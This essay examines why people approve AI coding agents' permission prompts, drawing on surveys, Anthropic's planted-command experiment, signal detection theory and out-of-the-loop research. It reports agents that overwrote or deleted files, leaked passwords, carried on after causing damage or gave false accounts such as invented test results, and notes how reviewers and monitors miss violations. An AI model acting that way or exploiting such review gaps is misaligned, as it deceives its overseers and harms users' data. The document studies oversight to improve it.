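Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 2,000 is harmful, careful reading catches 80% of harmful requests, and each one that gets through takes four hours to repair. The expected gain from reading is then 1/2,000 × 0.8 × 4 hours, or 5.8 seconds per prompt. If reading a command carefully takes 20 seconds, a programmer with 200 prompts a day would spend 67 minutes to save an average of 19. Approving without reading would be efficient, and by Moray and Inagaki's standard it would not be complacent. If each repair took 40 hours, the gain would be 58 seconds per prompt, and the same programmer ought to read every one.

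The calculation overstates the value of careful reading because it compares it with not reading at all. If a quick glance would catch half of the harmful requests, careful reading adds only 0.3 to the chance of catching one, and in the four-hour case it is worth about two seconds.

On the other hand, it treats all prompts as equally risky, which no sensible reviewer would do. Suppose that all of the risk comes from 5% of the prompts, such as deletions and changes to live systems. Each of those then has a one in 100 chance of causing harm. Even with the smaller loss of four hours, careful reading is now worth 115 seconds on each risky prompt. The best reviewer would approve the other 95% almost without looking and stop to study the risky ones. Most of this reviewer's approvals would look careless to anyone who watched only a few prompts.

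The person who saves time by approving quickly may not be the one who suffers the loss. If the login agent exposes customers' passwords, the programmer may lose an afternoon, the web shop may lose much more, and the customers may suffer harm that can't be measured in hours of work. Fast approval could therefore be optimal for the programmer and far from optimal for everyone else. An employer who calls the programmer complacent may be counting losses that the programmer doesn't bear, and could well be right to do so.

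Reviewers probably cannot know most of these quantities. If one request in 2,000 is harmful, a person who has answered 2,000 prompts still has a 37% chance of never having met a harmful one. Many users will therefore have seen no harmful requests from an agent that sometimes makes them, even if they notice every mistake, and the agent may change before they have seen enough prompts to estimate the risk. They also don't find out how good they are at catching harmful requests, because they don't learn which ones they missed. The size of the loss is hard to estimate too, since it depends on backups, on who else uses the system, and on how soon somebody notices. Reviewers know only the reading time well, because they spend it at every prompt. People who know how long reading takes but can only guess at its benefit will probably read too little, although this is a prediction that the approval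 rate does not establish.

### How reviewers say they spend their attention

People who use coding agents describe habits fairly close to those of the selective reviewer in the example. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, about 48% said that they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. Many look only at the part they think matters, such as the file name.

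They pay more attention when the stakes are higher. About 77% check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Several interviewees relax when the agent is working inside a sandbox, where it can do only limited damage. One prefers to do deletions by hand and also relies on backups and version control to make mistakes recoverable. These people are adjusting to the right factors in the calculation, even if they have never put numbers on them, because a surprising request suggests a higher chance of harm and a sandbox or a backup reduces the loss.

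A deadline is a weaker justification for skipping review. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something, reading none of it, then testing the result and shipping it if it worked. A deadline makes it harder to spare time for reading, but it doesn't reduce the harm of a deleted database, which may be even worse to repair in a hurry.

The survey can't establish whether people behave this way. Salerno and colleagues relied on self-reports from volunteers recruited partly through professional contacts and social media, and did not compare the answers with logs. There is some reason to doubt people's assessments of themselves. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents do, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described their understanding as partial or absent. And 63% of those surveyed had doubted whether an agent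 was doing what it claimed. If people misunderstand what a command does, they will also misjudge whether it needs careful review.

About a third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones, and "after that, I stopped caring". This could be reasonable learning, if the earlier requests were harmless and the person would have noticed a harmful one. It could equally be fatigue, or the same loss of attention that the flight simulation produced, and an approval log would look the same in each case. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference. A system that learns from a tired user's clicks may start granting permissions the user never really considered.

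## Why do people approve dangerous actions in a long series of prompts?

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which most people approved a clearly dangerous command in a permission prompt. The researchers had planted the command, so they knew that every approval was a mistake, but it is much harder to establish why people approved it.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not in their own codebases. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the answer. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6%.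 (Anthropic describes them as "paid professional testers" in its text, but a chart from Anthropic describes them as "paid developers", so it isn't certain how many of them read shell commands for a living.)

About 17% of testers refused the command when it came early in a session, and about 5% refused when it came after 50 or more other prompts. Anthropic had called this sort of decline "approval fatigue" in its earlier account of auto mode, meaning that people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. The term describes the drop in attention but does not explain why it happens.

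Anthropic also ran its automatic reviewer on the same commands, and testers refused a larger share of the commands it blocked than of those it let through. They refused 137 of the 937 it blocked (14.6%), but only 6 of the 116 it let through (5.2%). A gap of that size would rarely arise by chance. Presumably some commands looked more dangerous than others to both the testers and the model, which suggests that at least some testers were reading the prompts.

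### How much does fatigue explain?

About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early in the session. If all 1,053 testers had refused at the early rate of 17%, there would have been about 179 refusals instead of the actual 143. The decline in refusals over the session therefore accounts for about 36 of the 910 approvals, or 4%.

However, Anthropic has not published how many prompts it counted as "early." If it counted the first 20 or 30, testers may already have been paying less attention by the end of that period. The late figure also rests on few people. For the overall rate to be 13.6%, at most about 300 testers can have seen the command after 50 prompts, and about 15 of those refused it.

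A bigger problem is that the early and late testers may have been different kinds of people. Anthropic has not said whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If the prompt came halfway through each session, for example, people who clicked quickly would have met it after more prompts than people who read each one. Suppose 22% of the testers who met it early were careful people who refuse 60% of dangerous commands, everyone else refuses 5%, and careful people never reach 50 prompts. The early refusal rate would then be 17% and the late rate 5%, even if nobody's attention changed. Choosing the position at random would not completely solve this, since a slow tester might finish the session before reaching prompt 60.

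Developers do seem to differ in how closely they review agents' actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much freedom they gave their agents, while differences between kinds of work explained 2.1%. Developers who gave agents more freedom in planning, architecture or security work also reported approving actions without close review more often. If these developers also work through prompts faster, they would be overrepresented among the late testers.

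Anthropic's experiment has gaps, but the other evidence of approval fatigue is weaker and probably less direct. Salerno and colleagues rely only on practitioners' own accounts of becoming less careful over time. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people review requests less closely as a session goes on, but leave this for future studies to test. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that an agent that refers 500 actions a day to its reviewer can be less safe than one that refers five, but the argument comes from a model that assumes reviewers tire, not from a study of people.

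The testers also had little to lose, which may have made them unusually careless. Research on browser warnings had the same problem. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviewed laboratory studies of warnings about a website's security certificate, which is used to verify the site's identity. In one study, more than 40% of participants said that the laboratory had influenced them to click through, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task. In another, 53% of participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. *Replication* (2019) added a financial penalty to an online experiment with 1,236 people and found that the penalty had a significant effect on whether they complied with security dialogs.

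People may therefore refuse more dangerous commands on their own machines than the testers did. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic's experiment is good evidence that human review can fail badly, but 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of how often a programmer at work would catch such a command.

### Four explanations

Complacency would mean that the testers checked too little because the agent had caused no problems so far. In the flight simulations, people missed failures when other tasks competed for their attention and the automation behaved consistently. The testers also had other work, because they were taking part in a coding study, and the agent had probably asked for nothing alarming before the planted command. If complacency was the cause, testers with less to do should refuse the command more often, and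 so should testers whose agent has already made an obvious mistake.

Anthropic did not report varying either condition. Wu and colleagues found that developers who considered it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were somewhat more likely to admit approving code they did not fully understand. The correlation was weak (0.24) and concerns code rather than permission prompts.

Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, demonstrated the vigilance decrement (the decline in detection during a long watch) in 1948 while studying why radar operators missed targets. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps and press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. They had no automatic helper, so trust in automation can't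 explain the decline. If the testers' approvals came from the same decline, a rest should bring their refusal rate back up, and the agent's track record should not affect it.

This could explain why refusals fell during the session, but it doesn't explain well why there were so few at the start. Mackworth's observers caught about 84% of the jumps before they tired, whereas the testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands. The testers also should have had an advantage, because a permission prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it, while a jump of the pointer is over in a moment.

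Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. It depends on how many similar dialogs a person has seen rather than how long they have been working. Campus Technology's *Research* (2018) describes an experiment that studied habituation using brain imaging and eye tracking. People's neural activity and eye movements declined as they repeatedly saw the same security warning. Warnings that kept changing their appearance held people's attention significantly better.

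Habituation to one kind of dialog can also spread to others, which would help to explain the failures early in the session. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it, apparently because they had learned to click through such agreements. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) found that people who had got used to a frequent notification unrelated to security paid less attention to a security warning they saw only once, and were less likely to obey it. The effect was stronger when the two looked alike, and the paper attributed it to this resemblance rather than to fatigue.

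A dangerous permission prompt differs from a harmless one only in the command it shows, so a tester who approves a dangerous command at the fifth prompt may be following a habit formed by years of other dialogs. *Harder to Ignore?*, by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment with a design similar to Anthropic's. The researchers had people answer the same pop-up repeatedly, changed the text in one field, and measured whether they noticed. Some versions of the pop-up had visual features meant to draw attention to that field.

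People don't ignore every warning. When Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million browser warnings in May and June 2013, users clicked through only 9% to 23% of warnings about malicious software and phishing, depending on the browser. They clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's certificate warnings. The commonest kind, which concerned a certificate from an unrecognized issuer, also had the highest rate:

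| Chrome certificate warning | Share of all certificate warnings | Share that users clicked through |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecognized issuer | 56.0% | 81.8% |
| Name does not match the site | 25.0% | 62.8% |
| Expired certificate | 17.6% | 57.4% |

Users also clicked through the more common warnings faster, which Akhawe and Felt took as a sign of fatigue. But some of these users may have learned, correctly, that the common warnings were usually false alarms. Chrome did not remember earlier decisions, so someone who often visited a site with a faulty certificate saw the same pointless warning every time. Warnings about malicious software, by contrast, were almost always right. Permission prompts are more like the certificate warnings, because they come often and most concern harmless commands. In both cases, it is hard to tell whether people click through out of habit or because they have learned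 that there is usually no danger.

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss things because they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with a task resembling airport baggage screening, in which people searched cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Fleck and Mitroff later found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their answers, which suggests that many of these errors happen because people respond too quickly, and that they notice the mistake almost immediately. Some of the testers may also have pressed "approve" too quickly and regretted it a second later.

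One dangerous command among 50 or more is a rate of at most 2%, well within the range where people miss a lot. A tester who had seen no dangerous commands had even less reason to expect one. If rarity was the cause, mixing in more dangerous commands should make people refuse a larger share of them.

| Explanation | Refusals should fall when | Refusals should recover when |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Other work competes for attention and the agent behaves consistently | The other work stops or the agent visibly fails |
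| Vigilance decrement | The person has been on watch for a long time | The person rests |
| Habituation | The person has answered many similar dialogs | The dialog changes its appearance or the person has a break from dialogs |
| Low prevalence | Dangerous requests are rare | Dangerous requests become more common |

The fall from 17% to 5% fits all four explanations. As a session goes on, the tester has worked longer, answered more prompts, seen the agent behave well for longer, and gone longer without meeting a dangerous request. An experiment would have to vary these separately, for example by giving some testers a ten-minute break before the dangerous prompt and changing how the prompt looks for others.

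The low rate at the start is more informative. Habituation can explain it if people bring their habits to the session, and low prevalence can explain it if they arrive expecting danger to be rare. Complacency can explain it only if the testers already trusted coding agents, which many may have. The testers may also not have recognized the danger, perhaps because a prompt that shows one command can leave out what a person needs to judge it.

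### Sensitivity and the criterion

Signal detection theory separates two reasons for approving a dangerous command. One is low sensitivity, which means the person has trouble telling dangerous commands from safe ones. The other is a high criterion, which means a command has to look very dangerous before the person will refuse it. A programmer who doesn't know what a command does has low sensitivity. One who thinks "that looks a bit odd" and approves it anyway may have good sensitivity and a high criterion.

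Researchers have begun to apply the theory to human oversight of AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that people reached similar overall accuracy with different forms of AI assistance, but those who received recommendations required less evidence before they confirmed a suspect. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

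Estimating sensitivity and the criterion takes two numbers. Let H be the share of dangerous commands that people refuse, and F the share of safe commands that they wrongly refuse. In the simplest version of the theory,

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F), and criterion = −z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The criterion here is the distance between the average safe command and the point at which the person starts refusing. (Some researchers measure it from the midpoint between safe and dangerous commands instead.)

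Anthropic published H, which was 13.6%, but not F. The same H is compatible with very different reviewers:

| Safe commands wrongly refused | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 3% | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 13.6% | 0 | 1.1 |

If testers wrongly refused one safe command in 1,000, they would be fairly good at recognizing danger but very reluctant to refuse. If they refused 13.6% of safe commands, they could not tell safe commands from dangerous ones at all, which is unlikely given the contrast between the commands that the automatic reviewer blocked and those it allowed. In normal use, people refuse about 3% of prompts, but those are different people with different requests, and many of their refusals have nothing to do with danger.

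The fall in refusals could likewise reflect either a higher criterion or lower sensitivity. Suppose that early in a session testers wrongly refused 2% of safe commands. If only their criterion rose, they would refuse about 0.3% of safe commands by the time they refused 5% of dangerous ones. If only their sensitivity fell, they would still refuse 2% of safe commands. The testers answered many other prompts, so anyone with the full records could probably check which happened.

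Even a tireless reviewer of constant ability might refuse fewer dangerous commands late in a session. Suppose that she starts with no idea how common they are and learns from experience. By Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a run of results, the chance that the next command is dangerous is 1 in 12 after ten safe ones and 1 in 52 after fifty. If she considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, her best criterion is

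(sensitivity ÷ 2) + ln(odds that the command is safe) ÷ sensitivity.

With a sensitivity of 2, her criterion rises from 2.2 to 3.0 as the odds go from 11:1 to 51:1, and the share of dangerous commands she refuses falls from 42% to 17%. Approving a dangerous command is usually much worse than refusing a safe one, so in practice her criterion should be lower at both odds, but it would rise by the same amount. Raising it is a reasonable response to the evidence she has, but it would look like approval fatigue in Anthropic's results.

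Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, reports both numbers needed to apply the theory. Yan had people outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve or refuse every action refused these seven 59.6% of the time and wrongly refused the others about 5.9% of the time. Treating the group as a single reviewer gives a sensitivity of about 1.8. Anthropic's testers would have matched that if they had refused only about one safe command in 500.

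The comparison is rough, because Yan's participants were judging whether an action went too far, not whether it was dangerous. Thirty of the 34 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they were happy to have it made, but only seven approved a public post saying the user was travelling. The tasks also differed in most of the ways that matter for the four explanations. Yan's sessions were short, with only 18 decisions and no coding to do, and bad requests were common.

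Yan's results offer a limited test of the low-prevalence explanation too. Another group of 44 people saw only ten prompts, because a model had already approved eight harmless actions. Bad requests made up 70% of this group's prompts, compared with 39% for the first group, yet people refused 53.9% of them, slightly less than the first group did. If rarity alone determined refusals, they should have refused a larger share. But 39% is already far from rare, and people who know a model is filtering the requests may relax for that reason.

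Refusing more requests doesn't necessarily make someone a better reviewer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses signal detection theory to study language models that accept or reject other systems' recommendations. It proposes that a longer record of the steps behind a recommendation can make these models more likely to reject it, so they reject more correct work without getting better at spotting errors. A human reviewer who refuses half of all dangerous commands and half of all safe ones has a sensitivity of zero, where sensitivity measures how well the reviewer tells the two apart.

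Even if we knew how often testers refused safe commands, we couldn't identify the cause. A low-prevalence effect should mainly raise the criterion, but researchers have found changes in both criterion and sensitivity in vigilance tasks. The theory also assumes that people examine every command, at least briefly. If 15% of testers read the prompt and caught 90% of the dangerous commands, while everyone else approved without reading, the overall refusal rate for dangerous commands would be 13.5%, almost exactly what Anthropic found. The formula would then give a poor average sensitivity that described neither group, since the testers who read the prompt would be very good at catching dangerous commands and the rest would not have examined them at all.

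Reading times would help to separate these cases. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends tracking whether people spend less time on each review while their approval rate stays the same, or fail to slow down when the agent's actions become more complex. Akhawe and Felt used a similar measure for certificate warnings. They found that 47% of the users who clicked through decided within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left the page decided within 3.5 seconds. Anthropic has not published reading times for its testers.

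### Does the result fit the definition of complacency?

The first condition in Parasuraman and Manzey's definition of complacency is that a person is monitoring an automated system. The testers were answering direct questions, so the definition fits them only if reading the command counts as monitoring. Extending the definition this way is reasonable, because people in the flight simulation could miss a failure while looking straight at the gauges.

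The person must also monitor less than some standard or optimum requires. Anthropic's standard was that testers should refuse a clearly dangerous command, which applies to their answers rather than their attention. A tester could fail by misunderstanding a command they had read carefully, or pass by refusing it by accident. It is also unclear how closely the testers should have read. In a disposable environment where mistakes do no harm, the best strategy for someone who wants to finish the task might be to read almost nothing. That would be too little by a standard based on real work, but Anthropic would then need to show that the testers had this habit in their real work and had not adopted it for the study.

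The definition's last requirement is that performance observably suffer as a result. The 910 approvals are failures even though nothing dangerous ran, since missing the engine failures in the flight simulation did no damage either. But there is no evidence that too little monitoring caused the approvals. If the testers who approved the command had typically spent one second on it and those who refused it ten, complacency would be a plausible description, but so would habituation. If both groups had typically spent ten seconds, most of the approvals would be failures to understand the command, and calling the testers complacent would be a mistake.

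## Does approving isolated actions put people out of the loop?

A person can read a permission prompt carefully and still not know enough to answer it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the outside auditor. The agent wrongly copies raw invoice rows into report.csv. Some steps later, it asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. Only the file's contents make the request forbidden, and the prompt doesn't show them.

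The reviewer in this example lacks situation awareness, which the human factors engineer Mica Endsley divides into three levels. Perception is noticing the relevant facts, such as the agent having built report.csv from raw rows. Comprehension is understanding what those facts mean for one's goals, here that the file breaks the user's restriction. Projection is foreseeing what will happen next, here that the auditor will receive data the user meant to withhold. A reviewer who never learns where the file came from has little chance of reaching the second and third levels.

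People are out of the loop when a machine has been doing the work and, as a result, they have too little situation awareness to notice a failure or take over. An agent that stops for approval before every action keeps its user in the loop only if seeing the work one request at a time gives the user enough understanding to do both.

### What people lose when a machine decides

In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects situation awareness, using a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision. Some participants made the decisions themselves, some shared them with the system, and some left them entirely to the system. The system then failed, and everyone had to decide without it. People who had relied on it took longer to decide and had poorer situation awareness. Awareness fell most under full automation and less when people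 kept some part in the decision.

These people knew the facts in front of them about as well as people who had worked by hand, but they understood less well what the facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had switched from actively working things out to passively taking them in. This is hard to call complacency in Parasuraman and Manzey's sense, which requires too little monitoring, because people who still know the facts have probably been monitoring reasonably well.

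Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a "passive information processor" who observes what another controller does, tries to understand it, and accepts or rejects it. This role closely matches answering permission prompts. Kaber and Endsley consider the person in it out of the loop, even though that person has the final word. They link complacency mainly to a different role, the monitor, who scans displays and waits for something to go wrong. The passive information processor has trouble because people who take no part in the work understand it poorly. On this account, a programmer who approves forty commands may lose track of the job even while attending to every prompt.

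Later experiments suggest that making decisions doesn't always keep people more aware of what is happening. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had 30 people carry out a fast-moving control task with different kinds of computer help. Situation awareness was higher, and workload lower, when the computer chose between the options. But people recovered worse from a failure if the computer had also been carrying out the actions. Choosing under time pressure may take attention away from following events, while carrying out the actions may keep people ready to take over. If the same is true of coding agents, a programmer who types some of the commands will be better prepared for a failure than one who only approves them.

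Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, found the more familiar pattern in a simulated chemical plant. With more automation, the plant ran better in normal conditions, but people were less aware of the situation and coped worse with faults. In one group, the automation proposed several actions, the people chose one, and the automation carried it out. This group handled faults about as well as people who did everything by hand. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory, with 101 psychology students, found no clear differences in awareness, perhaps because the task overwhelmed the students however much help they had.

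A reviewer answering a permission prompt has less to do than the operators in Le Blanc and colleagues' study, who compared several actions. The reviewer sees one action and says yes or no. If the agent considered alternatives, it did so before asking, and the reviewer can answer without thinking about them.

### The argument that agents push people out

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that AI agents make the problem much worse. The user of an agent has to get a job done and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can read them, so the user falls back on shortcuts. Meanwhile the user gets less practice at the work and gradually loses the knowledge needed to judge it. Developers may then treat the user's approvals as a sign of success when they train new agents.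 Those agents could learn to produce whatever a tired reviewer accepts, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

Studies of agents support the claim that people take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu on experienced developers who oversee coding agents. The developers tended to assume code was correct if it passed its tests, and became "cognitively distant from the code they must review". A workshop paper by Catalan and colleagues gives early evidence that people rely mostly on quick, habitual thinking when they use coding agents. Several developers have also written about how hard it is to stay engaged. This evidence shows that the problem exists, but not how common it is or how much harm it does.

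The part about losing skill rests mostly on analogy. Mitchell and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", which pointed out, decades before AI agents, that automation takes away the practice people need for emergencies. They also draw on Endsley and Kiris, and on research about bored operators of uncrewed vehicles. Some of their evidence does involve AI, including an observational study of endoscopists who had used it during colonoscopies, and recordings of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But the endoscopists and essay writers were not supervising a system that carries out a series of actions.

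The feedback loop in which careless approval leads to worse agents is even more speculative. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of models that flatter their users and of agents that conceal failures. Those studies make the loop plausible, but none traced the whole loop.

Mitchell and colleagues summarize their position as "Oversight degrades the overseer". Most of their evidence is about people losing skill because a machine does their work, which would happen whether or not they oversaw the machine. A programmer who uses an agent and never reads its code would presumably forget at least as much as one who reviews every change. Reviewing might preserve some skill. To show that oversight itself degrades the overseer, researchers would have to compare people who review an agent's work with people who use the same agent without reviewing it.

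Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines by noting that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorize actions while a longer plan is under way. The difference is important, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey, for example, reported checking riskier requests more carefully.

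### Passive reviewers and uninformed reviewers

Passivity is only one way people end up out of the loop. In *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley also lists problems with vigilance, monitoring and trust, which include complacency, and changes in the feedback a system gives people. Kaber and Endsley describe a near-disaster that shows the effect of poor feedback. An engine on a Boeing 747 gradually failed over the Pacific. The pilot was passive, but the autopilot also masked the clearest sign of trouble by compensating with the rudder, so the pilot didn't notice. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

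A permission prompt can fail in the same two ways. "Out of the loop" describes a reviewer well if they have the facts but have stopped working out what they mean. If the prompt left out the facts, "uninformed" is clearer. Endsley's broader account covers both, but the difference matters because extra information helps an uninformed reviewer but gives a passive one more to skip.

In the invoice example, suppose that one user watched the agent copy the raw rows and didn't connect them with the file it later asked to send. That user was out of the loop. Another user was in a meeting and saw only the final request, and was therefore uninformed. (The second user was in a meeting because the agent was doing the work, so the two problems often occur together.)

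Neither user was necessarily complacent. The first may have watched the whole run and failed to draw a conclusion. The second could have read the prompt carefully and still not learned what was in the file. In Anthropic's experiment, however, the planted commands were clearly dangerous as displayed, so missing facts probably explain few of those approvals.

### Four versions of the same request

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the missing facts matter. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and asked each to approve or deny 12 agent requests involving email and calendars, documents, and purchasing. Half of the requests broke the user's rules. Each volunteer saw one of four versions of the approval screen, with 20 people per version, and the study collected 960 decisions in total.

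The plainest version showed only a short description of the action. Another added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. A third also showed the user's original instructions and a complete chronological log of what the agent had done. The last version, which Hossain and colleagues call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but connected them. For the invoices, it quoted the user's restriction at the top, highlighted the relevant events, and displayed the sentence "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" just above the buttons. It left the reviewer to judge whether the request was a violation.

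| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Questions about the request answered correctly | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Statement of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the plainest screen. Connecting the facts lowered them by a further 8.3 points, but this difference is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. They did not preregister the analysis and describe it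 as exploratory.

People also refused more legitimate requests as the screens showed more information, so some of the improvement could come from greater suspicion. Signal detection theory can separate this suspicion from a better ability to tell unsafe requests from legitimate ones. If we treat each group as a single reviewer, sensitivity, which measures that ability, rises from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the statement of consequences. The criterion, which is lower when people are readier to refuse, falls from 1.4 to 1.1. If only sensitivity had changed, unsafe approvals would have fallen from 55% to about 35%, roughly two-thirds of the total drop.

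Missing facts still matter less than the table suggests, because the two plainer screens left out the user's original instructions as well as the history. The user in the invoice example wrote the restriction and might well remember it, so part of the log's benefit may have come from telling volunteers about rules that a real user would already know. The 11.7-point drop in unsafe approvals from showing the exact details doesn't have this problem, because that screen added nothing about the user's rules.

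The statement of consequences also doesn't seem to have worked quite as intended. It should help most with violations that a reviewer can recognize only by connecting several events, like the one involving the invoices. People approved 29 of 80 such requests with the log and 22 of 80 with the statement, a drop of about 9 percentage points. For violations visible in the request itself, such as sending a file to a forbidden recipient, approvals fell almost as much, from 10 of 40 to 7 of 40, or about 8 points. When a violation resulted from a dependency that ran through several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. These groups are small and overlap, but the results give little sign that the statement helped by connecting events. A clear sentence next to the buttons may simply have made people pay more attention.

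People approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests even when the screen showed both the restriction and the consequence. These approvals are more likely to reflect inattention than those made from the short description, because people had the facts they needed. But some volunteers may have read everything and disagreed about what the restriction covered.

The study provides less evidence about passivity, because the volunteers were all new to the work. None had given the agent a job and then lost track of it, as people do in the out-of-the-loop experiments. A user who has followed the agent from the start might do better than the volunteers with a plain prompt, and one who has ignored it for an hour might do worse than them with a full log. The volunteers also knew that their task was to judge requests, made only 12 decisions and saw a violation half the time. These conditions should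 make people more alert than a long series of mostly harmless prompts would.

Fuller screens also take more time and effort to read. At 33 seconds each, 200 requests would take almost two hours. Raw workload scores rose from 27.3 with the short description to 43.0 with the statement of consequences, so a reviewer who had to study every request this way might soon stop trying.

The statement also has to be correct. The volunteers saw correct statements, but in real use a monitor would have to track which files the agent had used to make others. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer would get no warning about the rest, and might take the lack of one to mean that the request was safe. When the monitor blocked suspicious actions without asking anyone, the rate of unsafe effects for one agent fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. If software can recognize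 violations that reliably, there may be little reason to ask a person at all.

### Reports of agents damaging files

Prompts outside the laboratory often leave out important facts too. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents that misused files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described security weaknesses or demonstrations of possible harm. Agents overwrote source code, erased home directories and leaked passwords. Among the reports that made clear whether the damage was reversible, 40% involved permanent loss.

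User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including some of those 80, the user had approved a prompt that didn't explain what would happen. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but permits whatever the script contains. Other prompts showed a long chain of shell commands in full, but the chain was hard to interpret.

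Automatic approval is a different problem from uninformative prompts, because someone who has turned prompts off can't misread them. Zhong and colleagues conclude that too many uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. They may well be right, but the counts don't establish this, because people might also turn on automatic approval for a quick experiment or because the agent has worked well so far.

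The reports can't show how many people approved an obviously dangerous command without reading it, because Zhong and colleagues' only two categories for users are automatic approval and uninformative approval. Even with a third category, the count would probably be too low, since people who complain in public about an agent have little reason to mention that they approved a deletion after a clear warning. The reports also can't show what share of all approvals go wrong, because nobody files a report when a command works.

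In cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell when users became aware of the harm, 83% noticed it immediately. The true figure is probably lower, because cases in which nobody noticed are less likely to become public. Still, many users recognized the damage immediately, which suggests that they would have refused the action if the prompt had shown its effect.

The agents were a poor source of information about their own mistakes. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account, such as reporting invented test results, in another 11%. A reviewer who follows a run by reading the agent's messages may be like the pilot of the 747, watching a system that gives no sign of its own failure, and reading those messages more often wouldn't help much.

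### Facts the reviewer could have looked up

A fact missing from a prompt can still be easy to find. The user in the invoice example could have opened report.csv and seen the raw rows within seconds. If the invoices were highly confidential, it would be reasonable to expect the user to do so before the file left the company. A user who never opened attachments in those circumstances would be checking less than the situation required, which is much closer to complacency.

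"python3 setup.py" is a harder case. A programmer can open the script, but it may be hundreds of lines long and may run other programs whose effects depend on the computer's settings. Checking it properly could take longer than the task the agent is doing. If there is a good backup, it may be sensible to approve the command without reading the script.

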